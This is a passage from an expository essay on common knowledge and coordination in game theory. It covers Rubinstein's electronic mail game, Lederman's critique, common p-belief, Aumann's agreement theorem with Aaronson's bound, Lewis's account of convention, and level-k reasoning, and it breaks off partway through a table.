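Changing the penalty for a wasted trip from 2 to 0.5 doesn't change what Alice and Bob know about the café or about each other's knowledge of it. They lack common knowledge in both cases, but with the smaller penalty they can still meet almost every time.

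The result also depends on how the information spreads. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) describes a variation in which a mediator informs both players in the same way, instead of one player informing the other. The players can then coordinate on the better but riskier outcome with only mutual knowledge of which game they are in, provided messages get lost rarely enough. In the café example, suppose the mediator sends each player one message when the café is open. A player who receives hers assigns probability 1 − ε to the other player having received his. With a threshold of 2/3, both can go out as long as no more than a third of messages get lost.

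According to *Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of Rubinstein's game, coordination still fails when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. So the result doesn't depend on having two computers that exchange instant replies, but it does require a situation in which silence is bad news and going out alone leaves a player worse off than staying in.

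### Many levels of knowledge or none

On the orthodox reading, presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the game shows that no finite number of levels of knowledge can substitute for common knowledge. Players with a thousand levels behave as if they had never communicated. Lederman notes that the standard textbook on the subject, by Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, describes common knowledge as a prerequisite for everyday coordination and agreement.

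The economist Michael Chwe's model of revolts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, seems to support this reading. Ann, Ben, Carol and Dan are each willing to join a revolt if at least three of them join in total, but each knows this only about themselves and the people they talk to. Suppose they form a square, in that order, and each talks to their two neighbours. Each then knows of three willing people, including themselves. But Ann does not know whether Carol, who is opposite her, is willing. If Carol would never join, Ben would need both Ann and Dan, and he knows nothing about Dan, so he would stay home. Ann cannot rule this out, so she cannot count on Ben. The others are in the same position, so nobody revolts. If three of the four all talk to one another instead, their willingness is common knowledge among them, and they can revolt.

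In this model, however, a person stays home unless she can be sure of the others, so this is another case of guaranteed coordination. If Ann thought the person opposite her was 90% likely to be willing, and would act on those odds, she might well join in the square.

The electronic mail game does allow for risk, so it needs a different answer. Lederman's answer is that the induction assumes common knowledge of rationality, which the players are unlikely to have. A player is rational here if she chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff given her beliefs. Step 2 requires only that Bob be rational. Step 3 requires Alice to be confident that he is. Step 4 requires Bob to be confident that Alice is rational and that she is confident he is rational. Each later step adds a level, so the argument that they stay home after any number of messages, for lack of common knowledge about the café,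 requires them to have common knowledge of each other's rationality.

Lederman makes the same point about the generals. Suppose that a rational general attacks only if he believes that the other will, and that anyone who attacks believes that he is attacking. If the generals commonly believe that they both meet these conditions, they will both attack only if they commonly believe that they will. But suppose they have never met, and each thinks that the other might be a fanatic who attacks regardless. If both are rational and attack, each must believe that the other will attack, but he need not believe that the other expects him to, because a fanatic would attack without expecting it. Two rational generals can therefore attack together without common belief that they will. They can do so even if each is sure that the other is no fanatic, provided there is a similar doubt a few levels further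 up, about what each believes the other believes.

He also works through an example of the electronic mail game, with ε at 10%. Suppose Alice is either reckless or careful. If she is reckless, she goes out once her computer has sent one message, though the calculation at step 3 shows this is a mistake. If she is careful, she waits until it has sent two. Bob is either trusting, and goes out after one message, or wary, and goes out after two.

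A trusting Bob thinks Alice is reckless with probability 0.6. When his computer has sent one message, he is sure to meet a reckless Alice and has a 9/19 chance of meeting a careful one. His chance of meeting her is therefore about 0.79, which is above 2/3, so it is rational for him to go out. A careful Alice thinks Bob is trusting with probability 0.6, so by the same calculation it is rational for her to go out once her computer has sent two messages. A wary Bob is certain that Alice is careful, so he too can rationally go out after two. If Alice is actually careful and Bob is actually wary, both are rational, each is certain that the other is rational, and they meet whenever both computers have sent at least two messages. This is possible only because Alice suspects that Bob might suspect her of being reckless. Lederman adds that the suspicion can occur at any level of beliefs about beliefs,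 however high.

The example shows that a doubt about rationality can stop the induction, but not that ordinary people have a doubt of the right size at the right level, and 0.6 is a lot of suspicion. The experiments Lederman cites give some support, since people playing close relatives of the game for the first time often go out after only a few messages. When he was writing, the most popular explanations of such behaviour used models with limited depth of reasoning, in which people think only a few steps ahead. He says that these models fit laboratory results better than models that assume common knowledge of rationality, and he takes this as suggestive evidence against the assumption. But beginners may go out for many reasons, and people who have played against each other for a long time might behave differently. The philosopher Richmond Thomason has objected to Lederman's appeal to a commonsense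 notion of rationality, and argues for looking instead at how people's deliberation leads them to their attitudes.

Lederman's more general argument seems to me the better one, since it does not depend on the experiments. Whether a person's choice is rational depends on what she believes and wants. She does not have to be certain that other people are rational, just as she does not have to be certain of the laws of physics. Game theorists assume common knowledge of rationality because it makes their models tractable, much as physicists treat a planet as a single point. The electronic mail game relies on this assumption, so it does not show that people need common knowledge to arrange to meet.

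Lederman accepts that two players who do have common knowledge of their rationality would not coordinate. He says that this is no paradox, because the intuition that it makes sense to attack after several messages was never about such players. His position is consistent, but it has the uncomfortable implication that two ideal reasoners would gain nothing from a messaging system that two ordinary people would use to arrange lunch. One could equally conclude that the standard theory of rational choice is wrong about this game.

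### Messages people choose to send

Outside Rubinstein's game, people usually choose whether to reply. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, make messages voluntary and costly. The game then has several equilibria. In one, the players ignore messages. In another, which is the plan with one text again, Alice sends a single message when there is a reason to meet, and they meet whenever it arrives. Bob does not reply because a reply would be costly and Alice is going out anyway.

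De Jaegher explains that both sending a message and attending to one lower a player's payoff in this game, which limits how many messages the players will exchange. The efficient equilibria use either one message or one message and one confirmation. But in other, wasteful equilibria, each player insists on a long series of confirmations because the other does. Alice and Bob can therefore meet easily when messages are voluntary, but they won't necessarily do so.

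De Jaegher argues that the wasteful equilibria depend on an odd restriction. In Binmore and Samuelson's game, every message after the first must be a reply. Suppose Bob insists on receiving a confirmation of his own confirmation, but Alice's first message never reached him. If she is free to write again, she can send that confirmation anyway. Bob can tell that it is false because he never sent her anything to confirm. The question is then whether he should stay home to punish her.

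Bob has good reason to go out instead. If the café were closed, or if Alice were planning to stay home, she would have gained nothing by paying to send the message, so the message is a sign that she wants to meet. To punish her properly, Bob would also have to send a further reply to lure her out, and then stay home himself. He would bear the cost of that reply and gain nothing, so the threat is not credible. Once Alice expects Bob to go out after a false confirmation, she no longer needs the exchange that was supposed to come before it. De Jaegher concludes that only equilibria with at most one confirmation survive the usual tests of reasonableness, and that those with more are also unstable under evolution.

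Given these results, Rubinstein's conclusion seems to result from the automatic replies, though perhaps not entirely. *Faulty Communication* suggests that players may still fail to coordinate even when they decide strategically whether to communicate. People could also easily fall into the wasteful pattern. If Alice says she will go if Bob goes, and Bob says he will go if she does, each message calls for another. "I'm going" ends the exchange because the sender is not waiting for a reply.

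### When common knowledge of rationality does harm

Common knowledge of rationality can also leave players worse off when they send no messages. Suppose Alice and Bob each name a whole number of dollars from 0 to 100 without consulting each other. Both receive the lower of the two amounts, and whoever named it gets a $10 bonus. If they name the same amount, neither gets the bonus.

If both name 100, both receive $100. But if Alice expects Bob to name 100, she does better by naming 99, which gets her $109. Whatever Bob names, 99 is never worse for her than 100. If rational players avoid any number when another would do at least as well in every case and better in some, neither will name 100. If both know this, 99 is the highest number left, and the same reasoning rules it out in favour of 98. After a hundred such steps only 0 is left, and both get nothing.

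The extra assumption about caution is necessary. A player who only maximises her expected payoff, and who is certain that Bob will name 0, gets 0 whatever she names, so she could just as well name 100. With the assumption, common knowledge of rationality implies that both players name 0.

People who are less sure of each other would probably do much better. If Alice thinks Bob will name around 95, she names 94. If he names 95, she gets $104 and he gets $94. Competing shops are in a similar position. Each wants to charge slightly less than the other, which drives prices to the minimum only if each expects the other to follow the argument all the way through.

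Each player in the bidding game would gain by undercutting even if they had agreed to name 100, so it is not a coordination problem like the meeting game. But the reasoning has the same form as in the electronic mail game, where each player wants to be one step more cautious than the other. If Bob will go out after three messages, Alice wants enough confirmations to be sure that he has reached three. They may meet quite often because neither knows exactly how many messages the other is waiting for. This is fragile, since it works less well the better they can predict each other. They would do better to agree in advance that one message is enough and that neither will look for a reply.

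## What weaker shared belief is enough?

Alice and Bob can meet after a single text, even though Alice is only 99% sure that it arrived. They don't have common knowledge, but Alice has more than a private hunch that Bob might turn up. Monderer and Samet (1989) defined this weaker kind of shared belief precisely in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*.

### Belief with probability p

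An agent p-believes a fact if she gives it a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief in a group if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on for every level. With Bᵖφ for "everyone p-believes φ", the definition is

Cᵖφ = Bᵖφ and BᵖBᵖφ and BᵖBᵖBᵖφ and so on.

It looks as though the doubts must pile up, so that with p at 0.99 each level would multiply the probability by 0.99 again.

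The second form of the definition shows why this need not happen. An event is p-evident if, whenever it occurs, everyone p-believes that it has occurred. This is the definition of a public event with certainty relaxed to p-belief. A fact φ is common p-belief exactly when there is a p-evident event F such that F has occurred and everyone p-believes φ whenever F occurs. Monderer and Samet took this as their definition, and Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, credits them with proving it equivalent to the infinite list.

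Suppose that F is p-evident and has occurred.

1. Everyone gives F a probability of at least p.
2. Whenever F is true, "everyone p-believes F" is true as well, so it is at least as probable as F. Everyone therefore gives it a probability of at least p.
3. The same goes for "everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes F", and for every later level.

Each level gets its probability directly from F, not from the level below. F guarantees the whole hierarchy, so any level can fail only if F has not occurred, and everyone gives the whole hierarchy a probability of at least p. Multiplying by 0.99 at each level would be right if the levels could fail independently. Alice and Bob can therefore have common p-belief even if Alice slightly doubts that they do, whereas in the partition model any such doubt rules out common knowledge.

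In the example of Alice's text, there are three possible situations: she sent nothing, she sent a text that got lost, or she sent one that arrived. Alice can't tell the second from the third, and Bob can't tell the first from the second. Let F be the third situation. When the text arrives, Bob is certain that it did and Alice is 99% sure, so F is 0.99-evident. Both are then certain that Alice sent it, which makes her plan common 0.99-belief. No public event is involved, because a chain of doubts still leads from the third situation to the first. If the text gets lost, Alice is still 99% sure that they have common 0.99-belief, although they don't.

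Doubts do sometimes add up, as in Morris's example with six equally likely states. Alice's cells are {1,2}, {3}, {4} and {5,6}, and Bob's are {1,3,4} and {2,5,6}. The fact φ is true at states 1, 2 and 3, the actual state is 3, and believing something means giving it a probability of at least 0.6. Bob gives probability 2/3 to Alice's believing φ, which she does at 1, 2 and 3. He also gives 2/3 to her believing that he believes φ, which she does at 3 and 4. But she believes both only at state 3, to which he gives 1/3. Every separate chain of the form "Bob believes that Alice believes that Bob believes φ" holds at state 3, however long it is. Common 0.6-belief still fails at the third level, because it requires Bob to believe that several such things are true together.

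This could not happen with certainty in place of 0.6, because someone who is certain of two things is certain of both together. Morris proves that for any p below 1, however close to 1, there are situations in which all the separate chains hold at level p almost all the time, yet the fact is never common belief at any level above one half. He also finds that the separate chains matter when players keep adjusting to each other's latest choices, while common p-belief matters for which plans are equilibria.

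### Confirmations and common p-belief

A single text creates common 0.99-belief, but confirmations destroy it in the electronic mail game, where two computers confirm each other's messages until one gets lost. In situation n, the computers have sent n messages in total, and the café is closed only in situation 0. In this example, 1% of messages get lost and p = 0.6.

From situation 1 onwards, Alice knows that the café is open. In situation 1 Bob has received nothing and thinks the café is probably closed, so the first level, at which both 0.6-believe that it is open, begins at situation 2. In situation 2 Alice has sent one message and seen no reply. She thinks the probability that it arrived is slightly less than one half, so she does not 0.6-believe that Bob thinks the café is open. The second level therefore begins at situation 3, the third at situation 4, and so on. After five hundred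 messages, the first 499 levels hold and the next one fails.

Morris describes an example with the same pattern of uncertainty, in which the fact that corresponds to the café's being open is never common p-belief for p of one half or more, even when it is almost certain to be true. Common p-belief becomes possible just below one half. "Bob has received at least one message" is p-evident for every p up to 0.497, because that is the lowest probability Alice gives it when it is true. This is why the players could meet when a wasted trip lost them only 0.5, which put their risk threshold at 1/3.

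Limiting the number of messages also restores common 0.99-belief, but only when every permitted message arrives. The sender of the last message is then 99% sure that it arrived, and the receiver is certain. Every message arrives on 99% of open days if the limit is one, and on 37% if the limit is a hundred.

### From belief to action

In the meeting game, going out is worthwhile if the other player will go out with probability at least 2/3. Suppose Alice plans to go out whenever event A occurs, and Bob whenever event B occurs, and each always notices their own event. In the text message example, A is Alice sending the text and B is Bob receiving it. If Alice gives B a probability of at least 2/3 whenever A occurs, and Bob does the same for A whenever B occurs, neither has reason to stay home then. This holds whatever they do at other times, because if Bob also goes out on other occasions,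 Alice's chance of meeting him can only rise, and the same is true for Bob. So there is an equilibrium in which they meet whenever A and B both occur.

Conversely, take any equilibrium of the meeting game, and let G be the event that both Alice and Bob go out. When G occurs, Alice knows that she is going, and she would not go unless she assigned a probability of at least 2/3 to Bob's going. The same is true of Bob. So G is 2/3-evident, and whenever they meet, it is common 2/3-belief that they are both going out. The argument about the generals is the same, except that the generals demand a guarantee. A general who will accept no risk has a threshold of 1, and for him the condition becomes common knowledge, or at least common certainty. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, accordingly say that common knowledge is necessary for *perfect* coordination.

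This second half assumes that anyone who goes out has a good enough reason to. Lederman's reckless Alice violates this assumption by going out after one message, when the odds are against her. Rational players who suspect such recklessness can therefore meet with less shared belief.

Doubts about the payoffs slightly increase the confidence needed. Suppose Alice is p-sure that Bob will come and p-sure that the café is open. She may be only 2p − 1 sure that both are true. If she loses 2 when either fails, she needs 2p − 1 to be at least 2/3, so p must be at least 5/6. A text that Alice sends only when the café is open avoids the problem, since Bob learns from it both that the café is open and that Alice will come.

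Monderer and Samet's general theorem covers any finite game and any equilibrium that the players could follow if the payoffs were common knowledge. If the payoffs are instead only common p-belief, but with p close to 1 and on nearly every occasion, there is a plan under which the players nearly always do what they would have done in that equilibrium, and nobody could gain more than a small amount by departing from the plan. Both the frequency of exceptions and the possible gain shrink to zero as p approaches 1. The theorem guarantees that such a plan exists, but not that people will follow it. In the meeting game, staying home is still an equilibrium whatever Alice and Bob believe about the café. They also need to expect the same equilibrium, but this does not require common knowledge. Koessler reports a result by Aumann and Adam Brandenburger that rational players who know what each other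 expects will play a Nash equilibrium, even without common knowledge of anything.

A high overall chance of success is not enough for players who choose for themselves. In the electronic mail game, Alice and Bob would meet on 99% of open days if Alice went out whenever the café was open and Bob went out whenever he had received a message. An engineer programming two robots could accept this rule. But if Alice sees no reply to her first message, she has less than an even chance of meeting Bob, and she will stay home if she is free to. Once Bob realises this, the rule breaks down. Common p-belief accounts for this problem because it requires each person to be confident given what she has actually seen.

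For thresholds below one half, the overall chance *is* enough. Morris cites a theorem that he proved with Atsushi Kajii for events that combine something Alice can always check with something Bob can always check. If such an event has probability P, and r is less than one half, then the event is common r-belief with probability at least

1 − (1 − P)(1 − r)/(1 − 2r).

When r = 1/3, the fraction (1 − r)/(1 − 2r) is 2, so an event with a 99% chance is common 1/3-belief at least 98% of the time, however messages travel between the two players. As r approaches 1/2, the fraction grows without limit and the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

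This also helps with Lederman's sailboat example. Roman and Columba could each win $1,000 or lose $100 by pressing their buttons, so their risk threshold is 100/1,100, or 1/11. Suppose each presses if the mast looks at least 200 cm tall. In the worst case, it looks exactly 200 cm tall to Roman. If boats of all sizes are equally common and people overestimate height as often as they underestimate it, he thinks there is about a one-half chance that it looks at least that tall to Columba. That is far above 1/11, so he should press. If a mistaken press cost $5,000, the threshold would be 5/6, and no cut-off like this one would work, even for a mast of 300 cm. Roman and Columba may lack common knowledge, as Lederman argues, but they have more shared belief than they need for the game he describes.

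### Allowing for time

Common p-belief deals with messages that may not arrive. Messages that certainly arrive, but at uncertain times, call for relaxing a different part of the definition. Fagin and colleagues do this by changing the fixed point. Common knowledge of φ is the greatest solution of X ↔ E(φ and X), where E means that everyone knows. Let Eᵗ mean instead that everyone knows at some moment within a single interval of length t that includes the present. The greatest solution of

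X ↔ Eᵗ(φ and X)

is common knowledge within a delay of t. If Alice's messages always reach Bob within a second, then as soon as she sends one, they have common knowledge within a one-second delay that she has sent it. They would never have had ordinary common knowledge of it.

Common knowledge within a delay is tied to nearly simultaneous action as closely as common knowledge is to simultaneous action. Fagin and colleagues prove that if members of a group always act within time t of one another, then whenever any of them acts, the group has common knowledge within a delay of t that somebody is acting. If two generals, Alice and Bob, have a messenger who is certain to arrive within an hour, Alice can send the order and attack at once, and Bob can attack when he receives it. Neither then fights alone for more than an hour. Whether this is good enough depends on how long one division can hold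 out alone.

If the messenger is sure to arrive but might take any length of time, people can reach only a weaker state, *eventual* common knowledge, which puts no limit on the interval. Everyone knows φ at some time, past, present or future, and everyone at some time knows that this is so. This supports plans in which, if one person acts, the other will act sooner or later. Such plans are useless for an attack, but they may be all that two branches of a bank need to record the same payment. Fagin and colleagues note that no infinite list of levels defines eventual common knowledge, so it has to be defined as a fixed point.

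Both notions work best for facts that stay true. If a traffic light changes from green to red in front of two drivers, then within a two-second interval each driver has known that it was green and then that it was red. Neither notion helps the original generals, whose messenger might never arrive, so they need one that allows for probability as well as delay.

Often a coarser description of time is enough, and the definition of common knowledge can stay as it is. Suppose each muddy child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to take in what their father says. The children never have common knowledge of his announcement if time is measured in milliseconds, but they do if it is measured in rounds of question and answer. Fagin and colleagues argue that the coarse description is good enough if behaviour that meets the requirements in the coarse model also meets them in the fine one. The children's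 behaviour passes this test. A child who sees k muddy foreheads says no to the first k questions and yes afterwards, and those answers are right even if the children didn't all hear the father at the same instant, provided no child hears another's answer before giving their own. If the puzzle required the children to answer simultaneously, the coarse model would be misleading.

### What it costs to agree

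So far the shared belief has been about a plan. Aumann's theorem concerns shared belief about opinions. People who start from the same probabilities cannot have common knowledge that they now disagree. To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's probability for some event is a and Bob's is b. Then there is a public event M throughout which they have these probabilities. M is made up of whole cells of Alice's partition, and her probability is a in each cell, so the event's probability given M, which is an average over those cells, is also a. The same reasoning applied to Bob shows that it is b, so a = b.

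A similar argument works for common p-belief. Suppose it is common p-belief that Alice's probability is a and Bob's is b. Two events, one for each person, now replace M, and each has a probability of at least p given the other. The probability of the disputed event given both of these events can differ from a and from b by at most 1 − p each. So a and b differ by at most 2(1 − p), a bound Monderer and Samet proved. At p = 0.99, Alice and Bob can disagree by at most two percentage points. Morris shows that results of this kind hold under an even weaker condition, which is that the opinions would be common p-belief if both people ignored some of their information, as Alice would by leaving her confirmations unread.

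Neither theorem explains how people come to share their opinions. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis supplied a process in which two people take turns announcing their current probabilities, and each revises on hearing the other's. *On the Logic of Common Belief* describes this as a dynamic version of Aumann's result.

Aumann's four-state example illustrates this. The states a, b, c and d are equally likely, Alice's cells are {a,b} and {c,d}, Bob's are {a,b,c} and {d}, the event is {a,d}, and the actual state is a. Alice says the event's probability is 1/2, which tells Bob nothing, since she would say it in any state. Bob says 1/3, which rules out d. Alice says 1/2 again, and this time her answer is informative, because in state c she would have learned from Bob's answer that the event was false and said 0. Bob therefore rules out c and changes his probability to 1/2.

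Each informative announcement rules out at least one cell of the speaker's partition, so with finitely many cells the conversation must end, and it ends in agreement. The two may still agree without learning everything they could from each other. Suppose each sees a different one of two fair coins, and they announce their probabilities that the coins match. Both say 1/2, so they agree at once, but neither learns whether the coins match.

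Counting cells gives a very poor estimate of how long a conversation might take. Someone who knows the answers to twenty unrelated yes-or-no questions is in one of about a million cells. Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) gives a bound that does not depend on how much the two people know. Suppose they are estimating something between 0 and 1, such as a probability. To make the chance that their estimates differ by more than d less than q, they need at most about 1/(qd²) messages. The chance is taken over everything they might have observed.

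The reason is that every message spoken during a disagreement uses up part of a fixed budget. Let a be Alice's announced estimate and b be Bob's estimate once he has heard it. Given what Alice has announced, b is on average equal to a. It follows that, averaging over everything that might have happened,

average of b² − average of a² = average of (b − a)².

When Bob announces b in turn, the same equation applies to Alice's next estimate. So with every message, the average square rises by the average squared gap between the two estimates. If the gap exceeds d with probability at least q, the rise is at least qd². The square of a number between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(qd²) such messages. For a gap of 0.1 and a probability of 0.1, that is at most 1,000 messages, however much the speakers know. Aaronson also showed that the messages can be very short. Each speaker need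 only say whether her estimate is well above, well below or close to that of an imagined eavesdropper who has heard only the conversation.

Each message can require a lot of calculation. To revise correctly, Bob has to consider every situation Alice might be in and what she would have said in each, given what he had said before. In Aaronson's procedure, both agents estimate these quantities by sampling possible situations, and add random noise to what they announce, so that their conversation is almost indistinguishable from one between perfect reasoners. The time this takes does not grow exponentially with the amount they know, but it does grow exponentially with 1/d⁶. For a gap of 0.1, the exponent is on the order of a million. So the amount of information bounded agents have need not prevent them from agreeing, but nobody could carry out this procedure. It also assumes that the agents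 can sample from a shared prior. People who disagree about politics or medicine often seem to have different priors, and then no number of honest messages is guaranteed to bring them to agreement.

### Is this what people mean by common knowledge?

In ordinary use, "common knowledge" may just mean common p-belief, with p depending on the context. Meeting for lunch might require a p of 0.7, and a coordinated attack 0.999. That would explain why people talk as if common knowledge were easy to achieve when the strict kind is so hard.

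I doubt the match is that good. When Alice's text arrives, she and Bob have common 0.99-belief in her plan, yet she might well ask him later whether he got it. Until he answers, the plan is not open between them as the quarrel at the next table was between the two friends at dinner. People also speak of common knowledge in large groups where many members have plainly missed the news. Perhaps they mean that most people know, and that most people know that most people know. For a driver meeting one stranger at random, "90% of people know the rule" works much like a 0.9 probability that this stranger knows it. But for a custom that survives only while enough people keep it, the proportion matters rather than one person's confidence about another.

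Past experience may also explain much of how people coordinate. Two colleagues who have met at the same café every Friday for a year can each predict the other from habit, without forming a view about what the other believes. Their beliefs might satisfy the definition of common p-belief if someone worked them out, but that would not show that they went to the café because of those beliefs.

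## How do people act on common knowledge they cannot fully justify?

People coordinate on things that have happened only once, so habit can't be the whole explanation, though it may explain why two colleagues keep meeting on Fridays. When someone makes an announcement to a room, for example, everyone there immediately starts to rely on the others' having heard it. Few of them could say how likely it is that everybody was listening, let alone defend an infinite hierarchy of beliefs about it. They may still be acting reasonably, and David Lewis's *Convention* contains the earliest attempt to explain why.

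### Lewis's construction

Suppose a café owner tells Alice and Bob together that she will open at noon tomorrow. Call this situation A. It gives Alice reason to believe that the café will open then. Because she can see Bob listening, it also gives her reason to believe things about him.

Lewis used the word "indicates" for this relation. A state of affairs A indicates a fact to Alice if having reason to believe that A holds would *thereby* give her reason to believe the fact. *Reasoning with reasons* (Vromen 2023) points out that "thereby" is essential. Without it, the owner's announcement would indicate to Alice everything she already had reason to believe, including that Paris is in France.

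A is what Lewis called a basis for common knowledge that the café will open if A holds and meets three conditions.

- Alice and Bob both have reason to believe that A holds.
- A indicates to both of them that both have reason to believe that A holds.
- A indicates to both of them that the café will open.

From these, Lewis derived reasons to believe at every level.

1. Alice has reason to believe that A holds, and A indicates to her that the café will open. So she has reason to believe that it will open, and so does Bob.
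2. A also indicates to Alice that Bob has reason to believe that A holds. Suppose she has reason to think that he draws the same conclusions from A as she does. Then A indicates to her that Bob has reason to believe that the café will open, and she therefore has reason to believe this about him. Bob can reason about her in the same way.
3. So A indicates to each of them that both have reason to believe that the café will open. This is one more conclusion that they draw from A, and step 2 applies to it as well. Each therefore has reason to believe that the other has reason to believe that both have reason to believe it.

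Repeating step 3 gives every further level. The derivation resembles the one for a public event but needs much weaker assumptions. Alice does not have to rule out that Bob misheard, and the owner may even be lying. Lewis later regretted the name "common knowledge" because what people have reason to believe might be false.

### What justifies the assumption of shared standards?

Step 2 assumes that Alice has reason to think Bob would draw the same conclusions from A, and this assumption is not one of the three conditions. Lewis mentioned "suitable ancillary premises regarding our rationality, inductive standards, and background information", but he did not prove that step 2 follows from them.

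The best-known attempt to fill this gap is Cubitt and Sugden's *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003). They suppose that each person endorses a logic whose rules may be inductive as well as deductive. Alice has reason to believe whatever is self-evident in her logic or follows by its rules. A indicates a fact to her if her logic allows her to infer the fact from A. Step 2 then becomes two assumptions. The first is that if A indicates a fact to Alice, she has reason to believe that A indicates the fact to Bob. The second concerns only Alice's own logic. If she may infer from A that Bob has reason to believe A, and she has reason to believe that A indicates a fact to Bob, then she may infer from A that Bob has reason to believe the fact.

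The assumption about Alice's own logic is hard to dispute, since it only lets her combine two conclusions. So the argument depends mostly on the assumption that A indicates the same things to both of them.

Vromen accepts that assumption but objects to the rest of the reconstruction. A consistent logic can't give someone reason to believe two contradictory things, yet people often have such reasons. For example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which was a reason to believe he was a pacifist, but he was also a Republican, which was a reason to believe he wasn't. Cubitt and Sugden's logics also give everyone reason to believe every logical truth, however complicated. Vromen treats reasons as objects that people can combine. If s is Alice's reason to believe that A implies the café will open, and t is her reason to believe A, then the combination s·t is her reason to believe the café will open.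 This lets him prove Lewis's result while requiring people to have reasons for only a few elementary principles of logic, which bounded agents could plausibly have.

None of this gives Alice a reason to think that Bob shares her standards. Logic alone cannot provide one, because inferring from the owner's announcement that the café will open is inductive and depends on background information. If Bob has often found the door locked at noon, the same announcement gives him much less reason to expect the café to open. Alice needs some reason to think he has had no such experience.

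She could appeal to Bob's past behaviour. If he has usually responded to announcements as she would have, that is good evidence that he draws similar conclusions from them. But it is evidence mainly about the lowest levels. Bob would probably have turned up on all those occasions whether or not he had reason to believe that she had reason to believe that he had reason to believe the café would open. Past behaviour can hardly support the assumption at the tenth level, since people almost never do anything that depends on that level. Yet Lewis's derivation needs the assumption at all of the infinitely many levels.

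A more promising answer is that Alice may use herself as a model of Bob until something suggests that they differ. This rule covers every level of common knowledge at once, and people do seem to follow it. But Alice assumes the similarity without having checked it, so the rule can fail without warning. It is also weakest between strangers from different places, who most need a way to coordinate.

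In *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge*, Namachivayam (2026) tries to do without shared standards. Each agent has a "switching tolerance", the number of times she is willing to change her mind about a question. She has inductive reason to believe a claim if, on the evidence so far, she can start by accepting it and be sure of eventually settling on the right answer, without changing her mind more often than she must or than her tolerance allows.

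In one of Namachivayam's examples, Alice has to keep enough money in an account as security for Bob, who can check the balance whenever he likes. Checking can never settle whether the balance will eventually stay high enough for good. A narrower claim is that it will fall short at most twice and then stay high enough. Bob can accept this claim at the start, reject it at each shortfall, accept it again after each of the first two recoveries, and reject it permanently at a third shortfall, so he changes his mind at most five times. If he tolerates at least five changes of mind and the claim is true, he can come to hold a justified, true and stable belief in it. The claim implies that the balance will eventually stay high enough for good.

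Namachivayam then applies these definitions to a version of the coordinated attack problem. Scientists in separate laboratories run different experiments on one hypothesis, cannot talk to each other, and may each retract a verdict only a limited number of times. They want to be certain that they will end with the same verdict and will never settle on the hypothesis if it is false. They can do this if some fact meets two conditions. The fact must give each scientist inductive reason to believe that it holds. Together with each scientist's evidence, it must also entail both the hypothesis and the corresponding facts about the other scientists.

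Allowing that the scientists' tolerances may differ is an advance on Lewis. But the shared fact can entail that another scientist has reason to believe it only if her tolerance and the evidence she will receive are already settled. Instead of assuming that people have the same standards, the account seems to assume that everyone can take everyone else's standards for granted. This assumption is easier to satisfy in a laboratory with written rules than at a café counter.

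### From reasons to beliefs

Alice does not form beliefs at every level, even if she has reasons for them. Lewis described his hierarchy as "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". He thought that people would form only the first few orders of belief, because turning a reason into a belief takes some rationality, and higher orders take more. To form beliefs about Bob's beliefs, Alice must also have reason to think Bob is rational enough to have formed them.

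Vromen's reconstruction suggests why this becomes harder so quickly. Each level uses the same principles of logic but adds more parts to the combined reason, and Alice has to put the whole reason together before she can believe anything based on it.

Cubitt and Sugden worked out what it would take for everyone to believe at every level. Everyone would have to believe everything they had reason to believe, and A would also have to be a basis for common knowledge that they all did so. Alice and Bob do not learn from the owner's announcement that they are both faultless reasoners. Cubitt and Sugden regard these assumptions as unrealistic.

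The philosopher Margaret Gilbert dealt with the same problem by imagining that each person has a "smooth-reasoner counterpart", who perceives what that person does but has unlimited time, memory and reasoning ability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, on her account a fact is common knowledge only if it is open to the counterparts at every level and the real people know that it is. This fits the experience of openness quite well, since Alice hasn't thought through the tenth level but senses that nothing would go wrong if she did.

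Lewis's use of reasons also offers a reply to Lederman's sailboat argument that Roman and Columba can see a 300 cm mast without having common knowledge that it is taller than 100 cm. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept that conclusion but argue that the height of the mast is still public in Lewis's sense. Suppose eyesight is accurate to within 1 cm. Roman can't rule out that the mast is 299 cm tall, and he has reason to believe that *if* it is, Columba has reason to believe that it is between 298 and 300 cm. But he has no reason to believe that it is 299 cm, so the conditional gives him no reason to believe its second half. The chain down to 100 cm consists of possibilities that nobody can exclude, and Roman and Columba can still have reason at every level to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

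This explains how something can be in the open between two people despite a margin of error. But Bozdag and Roy assume that the stage provides a basis for common knowledge and that Roman and Columba share standards of reasoning. The hierarchy also doesn't include how strong the reasons are. Raising the penalty for a mistaken press from $100 to $5,000 makes pressing much harder to justify, but it doesn't change Roman and Columba's reasons to believe. Lewis's construction therefore can't replace common p-belief as an account of when acting is worth the risk, though it may explain where people's confidence comes from.

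### Reasoning that stops early

People who form only the first few orders of belief may be unable to follow the arguments that are supposed to stop them from acting. The induction in the electronic mail game, for example, requires one more level of reasoning about the other player for each additional message.

Economists have two standard models of players who stop reasoning after a few steps. In level-k models, a level-0 player follows some simple rule without thinking about the other player, a level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player chooses the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. In cognitive hierarchy models, each player instead expects a mixture of all the levels below her own. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) shows that the predictions of both kinds of model, unlike those of standard equilibrium models,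 do not depend on very long chains of beliefs about other players' beliefs.

A small example shows how this restores coordination. Suppose again that 1% of messages get lost and the risk threshold is 2/3, and that a level-0 player goes out as soon as her own computer has sent one message. If a level-1 Alice's computer has sent only one message, she thinks it slightly more likely than not that the message got lost, so she waits until it has sent two. A level-1 Bob can go out once his computer has sent one, because it could not have sent a message unless Alice's had sent one first. Repeating this reasoning at higher levels gives the following rules.

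| Level of reasoning | Alice goes out once her computer has sent | Bob goes out once his computer has sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 message | 1 message |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
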